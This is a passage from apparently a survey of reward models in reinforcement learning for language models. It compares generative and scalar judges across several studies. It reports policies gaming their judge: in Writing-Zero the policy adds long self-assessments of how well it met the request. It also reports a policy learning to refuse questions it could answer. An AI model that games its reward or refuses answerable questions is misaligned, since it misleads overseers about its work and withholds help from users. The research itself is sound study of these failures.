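| 3B generative, ranking | 36.4 | 55.6 | 45.6 |
| 8B scalar | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| 8B generative, probability of verdict | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| 8B generative, ranking | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |

With the usual reward, the generative judge's advantage on AlpacaEval was 0.9 points at 3B and 2.6 at 8B. The 8B scalar model did better on the other two benchmarks.

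Wang and colleagues blame the way developers turn verdicts into rewards. The usual method compares each response with a reference response from the policy and uses the probability of a favorable verdict as the reward. Reasoning pushes this probability towards 0 or 1. A slightly better response and a far better one may therefore both receive 0.99, and the policy learns little about the difference.

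Their alternative has the judge compare the responses to a prompt with one another, and rewards each response in proportion to its number of wins. If one response beats seven others and another beats four, their rewards are in the ratio 7 to 4, however confident the judge was in each verdict. Another version needs fewer comparisons because it compares every response with only a few fixed ones. With a vote over eight judgments, it raised the 8B judge's AlpacaEval result to 41.3.

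Ranking therefore recovered much of the generative judge's apparent loss. But the main comparison doesn't include a scalar model with its scores converted into ranks, so some of the gain may come from using ranks rather than from the generative judge. Other language models scored the chat benchmarks, so higher scores there could include some reward hacking.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference in Chinese creative writing. The scalar model did better on a fixed test, with 64.7% against 57.5% for a generative judge that wrote principles and a critique before scoring. But the policy trained with the scalar model came to produce unreadable text and added long explanations of how well its responses met the request. These explanations averaged 417 units of length, compared with 58 for the policy trained with the generative judge.

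The policy trained against the scalar model scored higher than the other policy on WritingBench, a public benchmark (8.87 against 8.29), but much lower on the researchers' own test (2.83 against 3.84). The evaluator in that test was another scalar model, so a bias toward policies trained against its own kind of judge can't explain the lower score.

The contrast was much smaller when both policies started from a model that had already learned to write by imitation. Human raters preferred the generative judge's policy in 28 cases and the scalar model's in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could be due to chance. The scalar model had also learned from about 200,000 preference pairs and the generative judge from about 10,000, and the two policies were trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. Jia and colleagues' results show that a scalar model can score higher than a generative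 judge on a fixed test and still produce a worse policy, but not that the scalar head was the cause.

### Biases that spread to new questions

A judge can also harm a policy that isn't exploiting it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs with different graders. They then asked which of a grader's errors affected the policy's answers to new questions.

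A judge's errors about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. A judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. A preference for a form of answer did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A surface bias may therefore do more damage in training than a judgment error that is equally common on a fixed test, because a policy can apply the same length and layout to any response.

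When a judge wrongly rejects answers to one kind of question, the policy can also learn to refuse new questions of that kind. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama policy refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

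To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The policy refused 31% of the questions about former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 97% when the grader rejected them all. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate barely showed the problem, because it refused less often on other subjects. A majority vote of five judges that shared the same doubt did not help either, and the two policies refused 85% and 95% of these questions.
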